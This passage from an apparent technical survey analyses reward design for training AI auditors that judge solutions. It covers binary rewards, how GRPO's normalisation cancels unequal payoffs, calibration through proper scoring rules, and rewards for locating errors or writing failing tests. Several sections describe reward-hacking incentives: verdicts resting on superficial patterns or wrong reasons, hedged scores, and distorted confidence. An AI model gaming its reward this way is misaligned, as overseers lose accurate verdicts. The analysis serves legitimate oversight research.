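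Bottman and Oblomkov calculated how strongly a group pushes the verdict on average, for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation:

expected push = (*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × (expected reward for flagging − expected reward for passing)

Their experiments mostly used other payoffs, but the formula also covers the binary reward, for which the last factor is 1 when the solution is wrong. With eight verdicts, the push towards flagging is 1.75 when the auditor flags half the time and 0.07 when it flags 1% of the time. The auditor therefore learns about 25 times more slowly from an error it almost always misses than from one it catches half the time.

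Xiong and colleagues ran into this problem with groups of four verdicts. Their model soon became so confident that it often gave the same verdict all four times, and its performance stopped improving after about 200 training steps. They loosened GRPO's clipping limit on increases, so that an update could raise a verdict's probability by up to 28% before clipping took effect, and left the limit on decreases at 20%. This helps keep unlikely verdicts from becoming too rare to be sampled again.

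Sampling more verdicts also helps. When *h* is 5%, sampling 16 instead of eight lowers the chance of a unanimous group from 66% to 44%, but doubles the compute needed for sampling. PPO avoids the problem because it uses a predicted reward as its baseline instead of the group's average. If the auditor passes a wrong solution every time and the predicted reward was above 0, PPO makes each of those passes less likely.

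A finer reward can rank outputs that all fail. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a binary reward with a finer one for a model that writes code and has to satisfy a proof checker. The binary reward was 1 if the whole proof succeeded and 0 otherwise, while the finer one also gave credit for each condition the model proved. On a repair task, the success rate was 75.2% with the binary reward and 76.7% with the finer one. On writing new code, the rates were 71.0% and 93.5%. That model writes solutions, which can fail to different degrees. An auditor's wrong verdicts on the same solution are all equally wrong, so a finer reward can't rank them unless the trainer also scores something else, such as the auditor's confidence or its explanation.

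### What training on verdicts has achieved

Yang and colleagues trained DeepCritic with a reward of 1 or 0, similar to the fixed binary reward, but the critic's judgment is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. A critic that flags a wrong solution but names a step other than the first wrong one earns nothing.

Requiring the critic to name the step with the error raises the threshold for flagging. Suppose the critic names the right step in 70% of the wrong solutions it flags. If *p* is the probability that a solution is wrong, a flag earns 0.7*p* on average and a pass earns 1 − *p*, so flagging pays only when *p* is above 59%. If the critic can locate the error only half the time, the threshold is 67%. This gives the critic an incentive to pass solutions it correctly judges to be probably wrong when it can't locate the error.

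DeepCritic started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had an average F1 score of 34.1 across the test sets. Fine-tuning on about 4,500 long critiques, written with the help of a larger model, raised this to 54.1. Reinforcement learning then produced the gains reported in the previous section. The figures below separate wrong solutions from right ones to show where the improvement came from. For wrong solutions, they count only judgments that located the error at the correct step.

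| Model | MATH, wrong solutions | MATH, right solutions | OlympiadBench, wrong solutions | OlympiadBench, right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 86.0% | 15.0% | 86.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 47.0% | 87.7% | 32.8% | 76.7% |
| After RL, sampled labels | 57.4% | 77.3% | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| After RL, human labels | 64.3% | 84.2% | 52.3% | 72.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the critic much better at locating errors but somewhat more prone to false alarms. On correct solutions to olympiad problems, the false-alarm rate rose from 23% to 27% with human labels and to 32% with sampled labels. Whether the trained critic is more useful in practice depends on how many solutions contain errors. If nearly all of them are correct, a false-alarm rate of 27% would produce far more false alarms than detected errors.

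Heimdall had the simpler task of judging whether a solution's final answer was correct. Shi and Jin gave it a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and trained it with PPO on solutions to competition problems. A program had labelled these solutions by comparing their final answers with the correct ones. On solutions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Heimdall's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to do the same task, reached 80.9%.

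Shi and Jin also used the 2024 problems to choose which version of Heimdall to keep, so 94.5% is probably a little too high. The 2025 problems are a fairer test, and on these Heimdall's accuracy was 90.1% for solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% for solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model had produced Heimdall's training data. But Gemini solved most of these problems, so a verifier that passed every solution would also have scored well on Gemini's.

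Heimdall was then tested on ten olympiad proofs, a type of problem absent from its training. It judged nine correctly, including seven of the eight flawed proofs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since flagging all ten as flawed would have given eight correct verdicts.

Better verdicts do not always improve the final answers much. Yang, Guo and colleagues used their verifier to weight the votes when choosing among 16 solutions to each problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.2% to 63.0%, compared with 61.8% for a simple majority vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 58.2%.

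### Where the binary reward falls short

The binary reward has no payoffs to tune. A short program can compute it by extracting the verdict from the auditor's output, so there is no second model for the auditor to mislead. As long as the labels are sound, the auditor can only earn more by being right more often. These properties make the binary reward a natural starting point. Xi and colleagues used it to train their critic to judge solutions before they rewarded its advice, and Agarwal and colleagues used it as a baseline for adaptive payoffs.

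The binary reward's main drawback is that it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This suits some principals. With the values that Agarwal and colleagues assign to the four outcomes, a solution is worth flagging when it is more than 46% likely to be wrong, which is close to the binary reward's threshold of 50%. But the principal from the first section, who weighs the savings from caught bugs against the costs of checks and false alarms, gains 660 units if the auditor flags only the 100 bad-looking solutions and 840 if it also flags the doubtful ones, which the binary reward trains it not to flag. A different mix of training data can correct the threshold, but the trainer has to know the base rate of errors in deployment and adjust the mix if that rate changes.

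An auditor also earns the binary reward when it reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. For example, it might flag the faulty median program because it thinks the program cannot handle negative numbers. The program handles those correctly and actually mishandles lists of even length, but the auditor still earns 1. GRPO then makes every token of the mistaken explanation more likely. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a paper on an image verifier, warns that a model can earn this kind of reward by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

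Superficial patterns are a more serious problem than guessing. On balanced data, a pure guess is wrong as often as it is right, so training doesn't consistently reinforce guessing. But if a superficial feature, such as an unusual length, really is more common in wrong solutions, an auditor that relies on it gets more reward than one that guesses, and training will reinforce that reliance.

Right verdicts with bad reasons are fairly common. To create examples for fine-tuning, Yang, Guo and colleagues had a model write critiques using the reference solution, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. When people checked small samples of these critiques, they found incorrect content in 20% to 23% of them. A binary reward would have given each of these flawed critiques a score of one.

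A critic rewarded only for its judgments can still give useful explanations. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct revised its answers to 500 mathematics problems using DeepCritic's feedback, its accuracy rose from 77% to 82%. DeepCritic had to name the faulty step to earn its reward, and it had already learned from detailed critiques, so the result may not carry over to an auditor trained only to flag or pass solutions.

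A trainer can keep the payoffs at 1 and 0 but require proof of the verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with small logic puzzles, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned 1 only if it backed its verdict with a certificate that a program could check. The certificate was a derivation if the statement followed, or a full list of everything that did follow if it didn't. Throughout training, the model recognised between 90% and 99.5% of the statements that did not follow. For these statements, the share of its certificates that passed the check rose from 77% to 86% on one set of puzzles and from 66% to 77% on a harder one. With code, tests can prove only the verdict that a program is wrong, by finding an input on which it fails. A program that passes every test it is given may still contain an error.

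## Graded rewards for kinds of mistake, partial scores and confidence

A principal who minds misses more than false alarms, or the reverse, can put that preference into the reward by giving each of the four outcomes its own payoff. Suppose the auditor gains *C* for a catch and *N* for a correct pass, and loses *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss. If a solution is wrong with probability *p*, then:

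expected reward for flagging = *pC* − (1 − *p*)*F*

expected reward for passing = (1 − *p*)*N* − *pM*

Flagging earns more when *p*(*C* + *M*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*F* + *N*), which means that *p* must exceed

(*F* + *N*) / (*C* + *F* + *M* + *N*)

The binary reward has *C* = *N* = 1 and *F* = *M* = 0, which gives a threshold of 50%. The threshold depends only on *C* + *M*, the gain from giving the right verdict instead of the wrong one on a wrong solution, and *F* + *N*, the same gain on a right solution. A reward of 4 for a catch therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 4 for a miss, and doubling all four payoffs leaves the threshold unchanged.

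The table applies the formula to the example of 1,000 solutions, with *C* and *N* at zero.

| Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a miss (*M*) | Threshold | Solutions flagged | Catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 400 | 170 | 230 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | None | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the auditor does best by passing even the bad-looking group, in which four out of five solutions are wrong. Flagging those 100 solutions would incur a total penalty of 20 × 9 = 180, while passing them incurs only 80. A trainer who raises the penalty for false alarms to improve precision can make the auditor stop flagging anything if its evidence is never strong enough to meet the new threshold.

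Checking a flag can also have a cost. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor pays a fixed amount for every audit, whatever it finds. If each flag costs *K*, the threshold becomes (*F* + *N* + *K*) / (*C* + *F* + *M* + *N*). The principal from the first section saves 10 units per caught bug and pays 1 for a check and 2 for a false alarm, so the threshold is 3/12, or 25%.

In *AdsWorldEngine*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used unequal rewards at Microsoft for a model that decides whether to show advertisements in a chatbot conversation. The model receives 1 for a right decision, −1 for a missed opportunity and −2 for an unwelcome advertisement. Showing an advertisement therefore has the higher expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be appropriate.

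### How GRPO can cancel the payoffs

These thresholds assume that training maximises the average reward. Standard GRPO does not exactly do this, and when the payoffs are unequal, the difference can undo the trainer's choice of payoffs. *DeepSeekMath* defines the advantage separately for each prompt, and all the verdicts in an auditor's group concern the same solution. If that solution is wrong, every flag earns *C* and every pass earns −*M*. If it is right, every flag earns −*F* and every pass earns *N*. Each group therefore contains at most two different rewards.

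Call the higher reward *H* and the lower one *L*, and suppose that *k* of the *n* verdicts earn *H*. Then:

group mean = *L* + (*k*/*n*)(*H* − *L*)

group standard deviation = (*H* − *L*) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)) / *n*

Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

advantage of the better verdict = √((*n* − *k*) / *k*)

advantage of the worse verdict = −√(*k* / (*n* − *k*))

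The gap *H* − *L* cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Zuo and colleagues derive this result for their advertising model, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the same two expressions for rewards of 1 and 0.

The effect on the flagging threshold is this text's own calculation. Take a set of solutions that look alike to the auditor, so that it flags each of them with the same probability *h*, and let a share *p* of them be wrong. If *j* of the *n* verdicts on a solution are flags, the advantages above add up to a push of √(*j*(*n* − *j*)) on the log-odds of flagging. The push is towards flagging if the solution is wrong and towards passing if it is right, and its size is the same in both cases. Over the whole set,

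average push towards flagging = (2*p* − 1) × average of √(*j*(*n* − *j*))

This is positive only when *p* is above 50%, whatever the payoffs. Without the division, the same calculation gives

average push towards flagging = (*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × [*p*(*C* + *M*) − (1 − *p*)(*F* + *N*)]

which changes sign at the intended threshold, (*F* + *N*) / (*C* + *F* + *M* + *N*).

The doubtful solutions are 30% likely to be wrong. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, flagging them has the higher expected reward, but standard GRPO trains the auditor to pass them. If the auditor samples eight verdicts and currently flags half the time, the average push toward flagging is +0.88 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards and −1.48 with it. Under standard GRPO, all three sets of payoffs in the table would produce the same auditor, which flags only the 100 bad-looking solutions.

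A result about very large groups confirms this. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), standard GRPO with such groups maximises 2 arcsin √*q*, where *q* is the chance of a successful output, while the version without the division maximises *q*. For the auditor, *q* is *h* on wrong solutions and 1 − *h* on right ones. Since arcsin √*h* and arcsin √(1 − *h*) add up to a constant, the average of 2 arcsin √*q* over the set is (2*p* − 1) × 2 arcsin √*h* plus a constant. When *p* is above 50%, this average is highest if the auditor always flags, and when *p* is below 50%, it is highest if the auditor never flags.

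The calculation leaves out clipping and the small constant in the denominator, which matters only if the payoffs are tiny. It also assumes that every verdict in the group has received its full payoff. Under random review, only some of a group's passes may be reviewed, so the group can contain other mixtures of rewards.

### Ways to keep the payoffs

The most direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this change in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), though their aim was to remove the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard questions. They show that subtracting the mean leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, and conclude that the formula should not include the standard deviation. Their reward was 1 or 0, so they had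 no unequal payoffs to preserve. Zuo and colleagues dropped the division specifically to preserve unequal payoffs. The gains they report are for a whole advertising system, so they don't show how much this change contributed.

Suppose again that *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, and that two of the eight verdicts on each solution are flags. Without the division, each flag on a wrong solution has an advantage of +3 and each pass has −1. On a right solution, each flag has −0.75 and each pass has +0.25, so the advantages on the wrong solution are four times as large, matching the ratio of *M* to *F*. With the division, this difference disappears, because flags have an advantage of size 1.73 and passes 0.58 on both solutions.

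*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a method that multiplies binary rewards by a factor specific to each prompt. Standard GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and removing that division restores it.

Dropping the division usually makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantages can shrink by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128, when rewards are 1 and 0. A trainer can offset this by multiplying all four payoffs by the same number, which doesn't change the threshold.

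The change shows little sign of harming learning. In a small test on grade-school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. However, the training was short, and the model was a solver rather than an auditor.

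Trainers can control the size of updates by dividing the advantages in all groups by the same number, which keeps the ratio between the payoffs unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch rather than separately for each question.

Weighting by example works even if the software insists on dividing within groups. After the division, the trainer multiplies every advantage by *C* + *M* if the solution is wrong and by *F* + *N* if it is right. The average push becomes

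[*p*(*C* + *M*) − (1 − *p*)(*F* + *N*)] × average of √(*j*(*n* − *j*))

and the threshold returns to its intended value. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, this means giving wrong solutions four times the weight of right ones. Sampling wrong solutions four times as often, as in the previous section, has the same average effect but needs more auditor outputs.

A third possible reward also breaks the cancellation, but only partly. Suppose a badly formatted verdict carries a penalty of 5, and a group contains four flags, three passes and one badly formatted output. With *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, the gap between a flag and a pass after the division is 1.86 on a wrong solution and 0.65 on a right one, a ratio of 2.9 instead of the intended 4. Once the auditor has learned the format, the third reward stops appearing and the ratio falls back to 1. A grade or a stated confidence keeps the rewards in a group varied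 even then. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* observes that GRPO's division distorts continuous rewards but doesn't generally discard their differences. Groups of two are an exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, however many levels the reward has.

### Partial scores

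A proof with a gap in one step is better than a proof that rests on a false claim, and an auditor can express this by giving a score instead of a verdict. A common reward for such scores is

reward = 1 − |auditor's score − true score|

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses partial scoring for a proof verifier, which gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

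The best answer under this reward is the median of the auditor's beliefs about the true score. Raising the answer slightly brings it closer to the true score if that score is higher, and takes it further away otherwise. The auditor therefore expects to gain by raising its answer if it puts more than half its probability on higher scores, and by lowering it if it puts more than half on lower ones.

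This can encourage hedging. Suppose the evidence makes a score of 0 45% likely, 0.5 10% likely and 1 45% likely. The proof is almost certainly either sound or fatally flawed, and the auditor can't tell which. The expected rewards are:

- answering 0: 1 − (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1) = 0.50
- answering 0.5: 1 − (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.55
- answering 1: 1 − (0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.50

Training therefore favours the answer that is least likely to be correct. More generally, the auditor should answer 0.5 whenever neither extreme is more than 50% likely. A principal who reads "0.5" cannot tell whether the auditor has found minor errors or is unsure whether the proof is sound or worthless. A reward of 1 for exactly the right score and 0 for any other would remove the incentive to hedge, because 0.5 would then earn only 0.10 on average. But it would give the auditor the same reward for scoring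 a sound proof 0.5 as for scoring it 0.

A trainer who worries about flawed proofs can keep the distance-based penalty but penalize scores that are too high more than scores that are too low. If the penalty for an excess is three times the penalty for a shortfall of the same size, the best answer is the 25th percentile of the auditor's beliefs instead of the median. With the beliefs above, the expected penalty is 0.50 for answering 0, 0.90 for 0.5 and 1.50 for 1, so the auditor answers 0.

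GRPO can also remove the difference between a half-point error and a full-point error. If every verdict sampled for a fatally flawed proof is either 0 or 0.5, the group contains only two rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation penalizes a score of 0.5 as heavily as it would have penalized a score of 1.

Absolute distance has the opposite effect when the true score can only be 0 or 1. The planted-error experiment in the second section used it to reward o4-mini's stated confidence in a proof. Suppose the target is 100 for sound proofs and 0 for flawed ones. If a proof is 60% likely to be sound, stating 60 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while stating 100 earns 0.60. The model therefore earns the most by stating 0 or 100, so after training its stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

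### Rewards for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated probabilities under which no statement has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other statement scores lower. The best known is the Brier score. Let *q* be the auditor's stated probability that a solution is wrong, and let *y* be 1 if the judge finds it wrong and 0 if not. The reward is

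reward = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²

The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines. If the solution is wrong with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*.

If a solution is 30% likely to be wrong, an auditor that states 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if the auditor states 0% and to 0.25 if it states 50%.

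The Brier reward favours distinctions that the binary reward ignores. In the example of 1,000 solutions, the binary reward favours passing both the sound-looking and the doubtful ones, so the auditor gets no extra reward for telling them apart. Under the Brier reward, an auditor that can't tell them apart and states 13% for both loses an extra 0.0125 per solution on average. The Brier reward still favours telling solutions apart at a base rate of 5%, where the binary reward favours passing everything. An auditor that states 1%, 8% and 46% for the three groups has an average Brier penalty of 0.039, compared with 0.0475 for one that always states 5%.

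Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the auditor gave to the actual outcome. The choice between this and the Brier score matters most for rare faults. Suppose 1% of programs of some kind contain a back door, and the auditor states 0.1%. The average loss from this tenfold understatement is 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms). If the auditor states 60% when the truth is 50%, the average loss is 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.02 under the logarithmic score. An auditor trained on the Brier score therefore has little to gain from learning to tell 0.1% from 1%, even though a principal might act on the difference.

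The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so an auditor that states a 0% chance of error for a wrong solution would receive a reward of minus infinity. Trainers prevent this by setting a minimum probability, but a minimum of 1% would prevent the auditor from expressing the distinction in the example.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues combined a binary reward with a Brier score to train models that answer questions and state how likely their answers are to be right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define it,

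reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64.

The first term is needed because the model chooses its own answer. With the Brier score alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model whose answer is right with probability *p*, and which states *p* as its confidence, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the model could sometimes earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer that is 50% likely to be right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

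An auditor of someone else's solution cannot make its prediction easier by making the solution worse, so the logarithmic score is safe in this respect without an extra term.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

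| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions like those in training. On mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 72.7%. Asking the model to write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number also helped, but much less than the reward did. On HotpotQA, this only lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the binary reward from 0.37 to 0.34.

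These models judged their own answers. The separate classifier is closer to an auditor because it reads the question and another model's solution. Damani and colleagues trained it by ordinary classification, with the logarithmic score as its loss. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, its calibration error was worse than RLCR's, at 0.33 compared with 0.25. So a separate model can learn calibrated confidence, but this experiment does not test whether reinforcement learning would teach it better than classification.

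*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also trained models to express uncertainty about their own answers. Removing GRPO's division, as Damani and colleagues had done, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for faithful confidence by 0.06 on average.

### What the division does to stated confidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation affects calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect cells, and rewarded it with the logarithmic score of its predictions against real experimental results. The model was therefore predicting experimental outcomes, not whether a solution was correct. The calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO, 0.036 without the division, and 0.038 with PPO, which also omits the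 division. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for every method, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO trained the model to output the lowest allowed value whenever the true probability was below 50% and the highest whenever it was above.

The cause is the same loss of scale that cancels unequal payoffs. Suppose the auditor states values close to 80% for solutions that are 80% likely to be wrong. When such a solution turns out to be right, the penalty rises steeply with the stated value, so small differences between stated values produce large differences in reward. This makes the group's standard deviation large, and dividing by it shrinks the correction for overconfidence. When the solution turns out to be wrong, the differences in reward are small, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them.

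A formula from a later forecasting experiment shows how far this goes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that in large groups, standard GRPO locally favours a distorted probability. To find it, divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For the Brier reward and stated values clustered around 80%, the standard deviations for "wrong" and "right" are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8. The favoured probability is then

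(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.8 / 0.2 + 0.2 / 0.8) = 94%

As the stated values rise towards 94%, the ratio becomes more unequal and the favoured probability rises further. Similarly, an honest 30% first falls to 16%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles and forecast events, using a Brier reward without the division. On one benchmark, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Part of the gain came from better searching. When they restored the division, the probabilities got worse while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Like the gene experiment, this supports dropping the division when stated confidence is the goal, but neither experiment involved training a model to audit solutions.

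### Setting the threshold after training

If the auditor's confidence is calibrated, the principal can wait until after training to decide how heavily to weigh misses and false alarms. The auditor states *q*, and a separate rule flags the solution if *q* exceeds (*F* + *N*) / (*C* + *F* + *M* + *N*). In the running example, a calibrated auditor states 5%, 30% or 80%. With the same auditor, a principal with a threshold of 20% flags 400 solutions, and one with a threshold of 75% flags 100. With two thresholds, a calibrated auditor could both check training data and comment on developers' code, the two uses that Trębacz and colleagues describe.

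The principal can also adjust for a change in the base rate without retraining. If the auditor trained on data in which a share *s* of solutions was wrong, and the base rate in use is π, then

adjusted odds of error = stated odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

An auditor trained on balanced data assigns the doubtful solutions a probability of 63%, or odds of about 1.7 to 1. At a base rate of 20%, the adjusted odds are a quarter of that, which is a probability of 30%. This adjustment assumes that right and wrong solutions still look the way they did in training, which may not be true when a new solver makes new kinds of mistakes.

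The judge's errors also distort the auditor's stated probabilities, because a proper scoring rule rewards the auditor for stating the probability that the judge will call the solution wrong. Suppose the judge rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For a solution that is 5% likely to be wrong, the auditor's best report is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 24%. A principal with a threshold of 20% would flag every solution. If the judge's error rates are known, the correction from the second section recovers the true probability, (0.2375 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 5%.

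Good calibration alone does not make an auditor useful. An auditor that states the base rate of 20% for every solution has no calibration error, but it gives the principal no way to choose among them. This problem shows up in the AUROC or the Brier score. Calibration can also get worse on unfamiliar material. RLCR's average gap of 0.21 on other tasks is larger than the distance from 0% to a 20% threshold. A principal who moves an auditor to a new kind of solution would therefore need new verdicts from the judge to check the stated probabilities before relying on the threshold.

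## Paying for the explanation as well as the verdict

When an auditor flags a solution without giving a reason, the user still has to find the error. A developer who gets such a flag on a 300-line program must reread the whole program to learn whether the flag is correct. If the auditor adds that the program returns 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the developer can check this in a minute.

Critiques with accurate verdicts do not always contain useful explanations. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on about 10,000 critiques of mathematics solutions, selected mainly for having the right verdict. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% before fine-tuning. But the solver's accuracy after reading the critiques was only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% after reading critiques from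 the model before fine-tuning and 14.4% with no critique. Many right verdicts rested on flawed reasoning, and many critiques located an error without giving the solver usable advice.

A trainer can ask another model to grade the explanation, but some kinds of evidence don't need a model to grade them. The auditor can name the wrong step, write a test that the program fails, or give advice that leads the solver to a correct answer.

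### Naming the wrong step

DeepCritic earned nothing for flagging a wrong solution if it named the wrong step. A more lenient trainer could give part of the reward, or all of it, for such a flag. Let *c* be the credit for a flag that names the wrong step, and let ℓ be the chance that the auditor names the right step when it flags a wrong solution. Naming the right step earns 1, as does a correct pass, while misses and false alarms earn 0. If *p* is the probability that the solution is wrong, flagging earns *p*[ℓ + (1 − ℓ)*c*] on average and passing earns 1 − *p*. The flagging threshold is therefore

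1 / [1 + ℓ + (1 − ℓ)*c*]

| Credit for a flag at the wrong step | Threshold if ℓ = 70% | Threshold if ℓ = 50% | Threshold if ℓ = 30% | Gain per flagged wrong solution from raising ℓ from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0) | 59% | 67% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Partial (*c* = 0.5) | 54% | 57% | 61% | 0.10 |
| Full (*c* = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Full credit for the wrong step leaves the threshold at 50% but gives the auditor no reason to look for the right one. Giving no credit creates the strongest incentive to locate errors but also the highest threshold. Partial credit is a compromise. The trainer can also give no credit and lower the reward for a correct pass to ℓ, which returns the threshold to 50%. The trainer would then have to keep measuring ℓ, because it rises during training.

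These thresholds assume that the trainer has dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would cancel partial credit whenever all the outputs in a group flag the solution.

Giving an auditor more credit for naming a step closer to the error can encourage hedging, as partial scores do. An auditor that suspects either step 2 or step 9 may get the most credit by naming a step between them.

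Location rewards reduce how much reward an auditor can earn by relying on superficial patterns. If an auditor flags a ten-step solution only because it is unusually long and then picks a step at random, it names the right one 10% of the time. However, the trainer needs labels for individual steps, which are either expensive or noisy. Some errors, such as omitting a case from a proof, also have no natural location.

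Auditors can learn to locate errors without step labels. Tang and colleagues rewarded their critics for correct verdicts and, later in training, for successful repairs. They tested the critics on ProcessBench, using another model to extract the number of the faulty step from each critique. Training raised the average F1 score from 49.7 to 68.0 for the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the one based on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepCritic, which was trained on step labels, scored 65.6, but it is half the size of the Qwen critic. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning, so it may have learned to check more of each solution.

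### Writing a test that the program fails

For code, the auditor can support its flag with a test, which consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. The test proves that the program is wrong if it meets two conditions:

- a correct program returns the expected output;
- the audited program does not.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) requires each generated test to agree with a reference solution and to make at least one faulty program fail. If the trainer drops the first requirement, the auditor can earn its reward by asserting that the median of 1, 2 and 3 is 7, which every sensible program fails. If the trainer drops the second, the auditor can earn it by asserting that the median is 2, which is true but exposes no error.

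Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, trained models to write such tests by reinforcement learning. Their training data consisted of 16,822 faulty programs by GPT-4o-mini, each with a description of the problem. The reward was the sum of three equally weighted parts:

reward = correct expected output + bug exposed + correct format

The model could earn the second part only if the expected output was correct. The table shows how often a generated test met the conditions. The hardest third is the bugs that untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exposed least often, so the last column exaggerates that model's weakness.

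| Test writer | Correct expected output | Correct output and bug exposed | Both, hardest third of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen 7B, supervised training | 31.8% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL on fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL with harder bugs | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

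In the last row, when the model exposed a bug, the trainer looked for another faulty program that passed the model's test to replace it. This helped a little, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of rewarding the two conditions. One version rewarded each condition separately, so an input earned a reward if the program failed on it when the trainer supplied the correct output. Another rewarded only tests that met both conditions.

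| Reward | Correct expected output | Input exposes the bug | Usable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate payment for each condition | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Payment only for both together | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All three parts, as above | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

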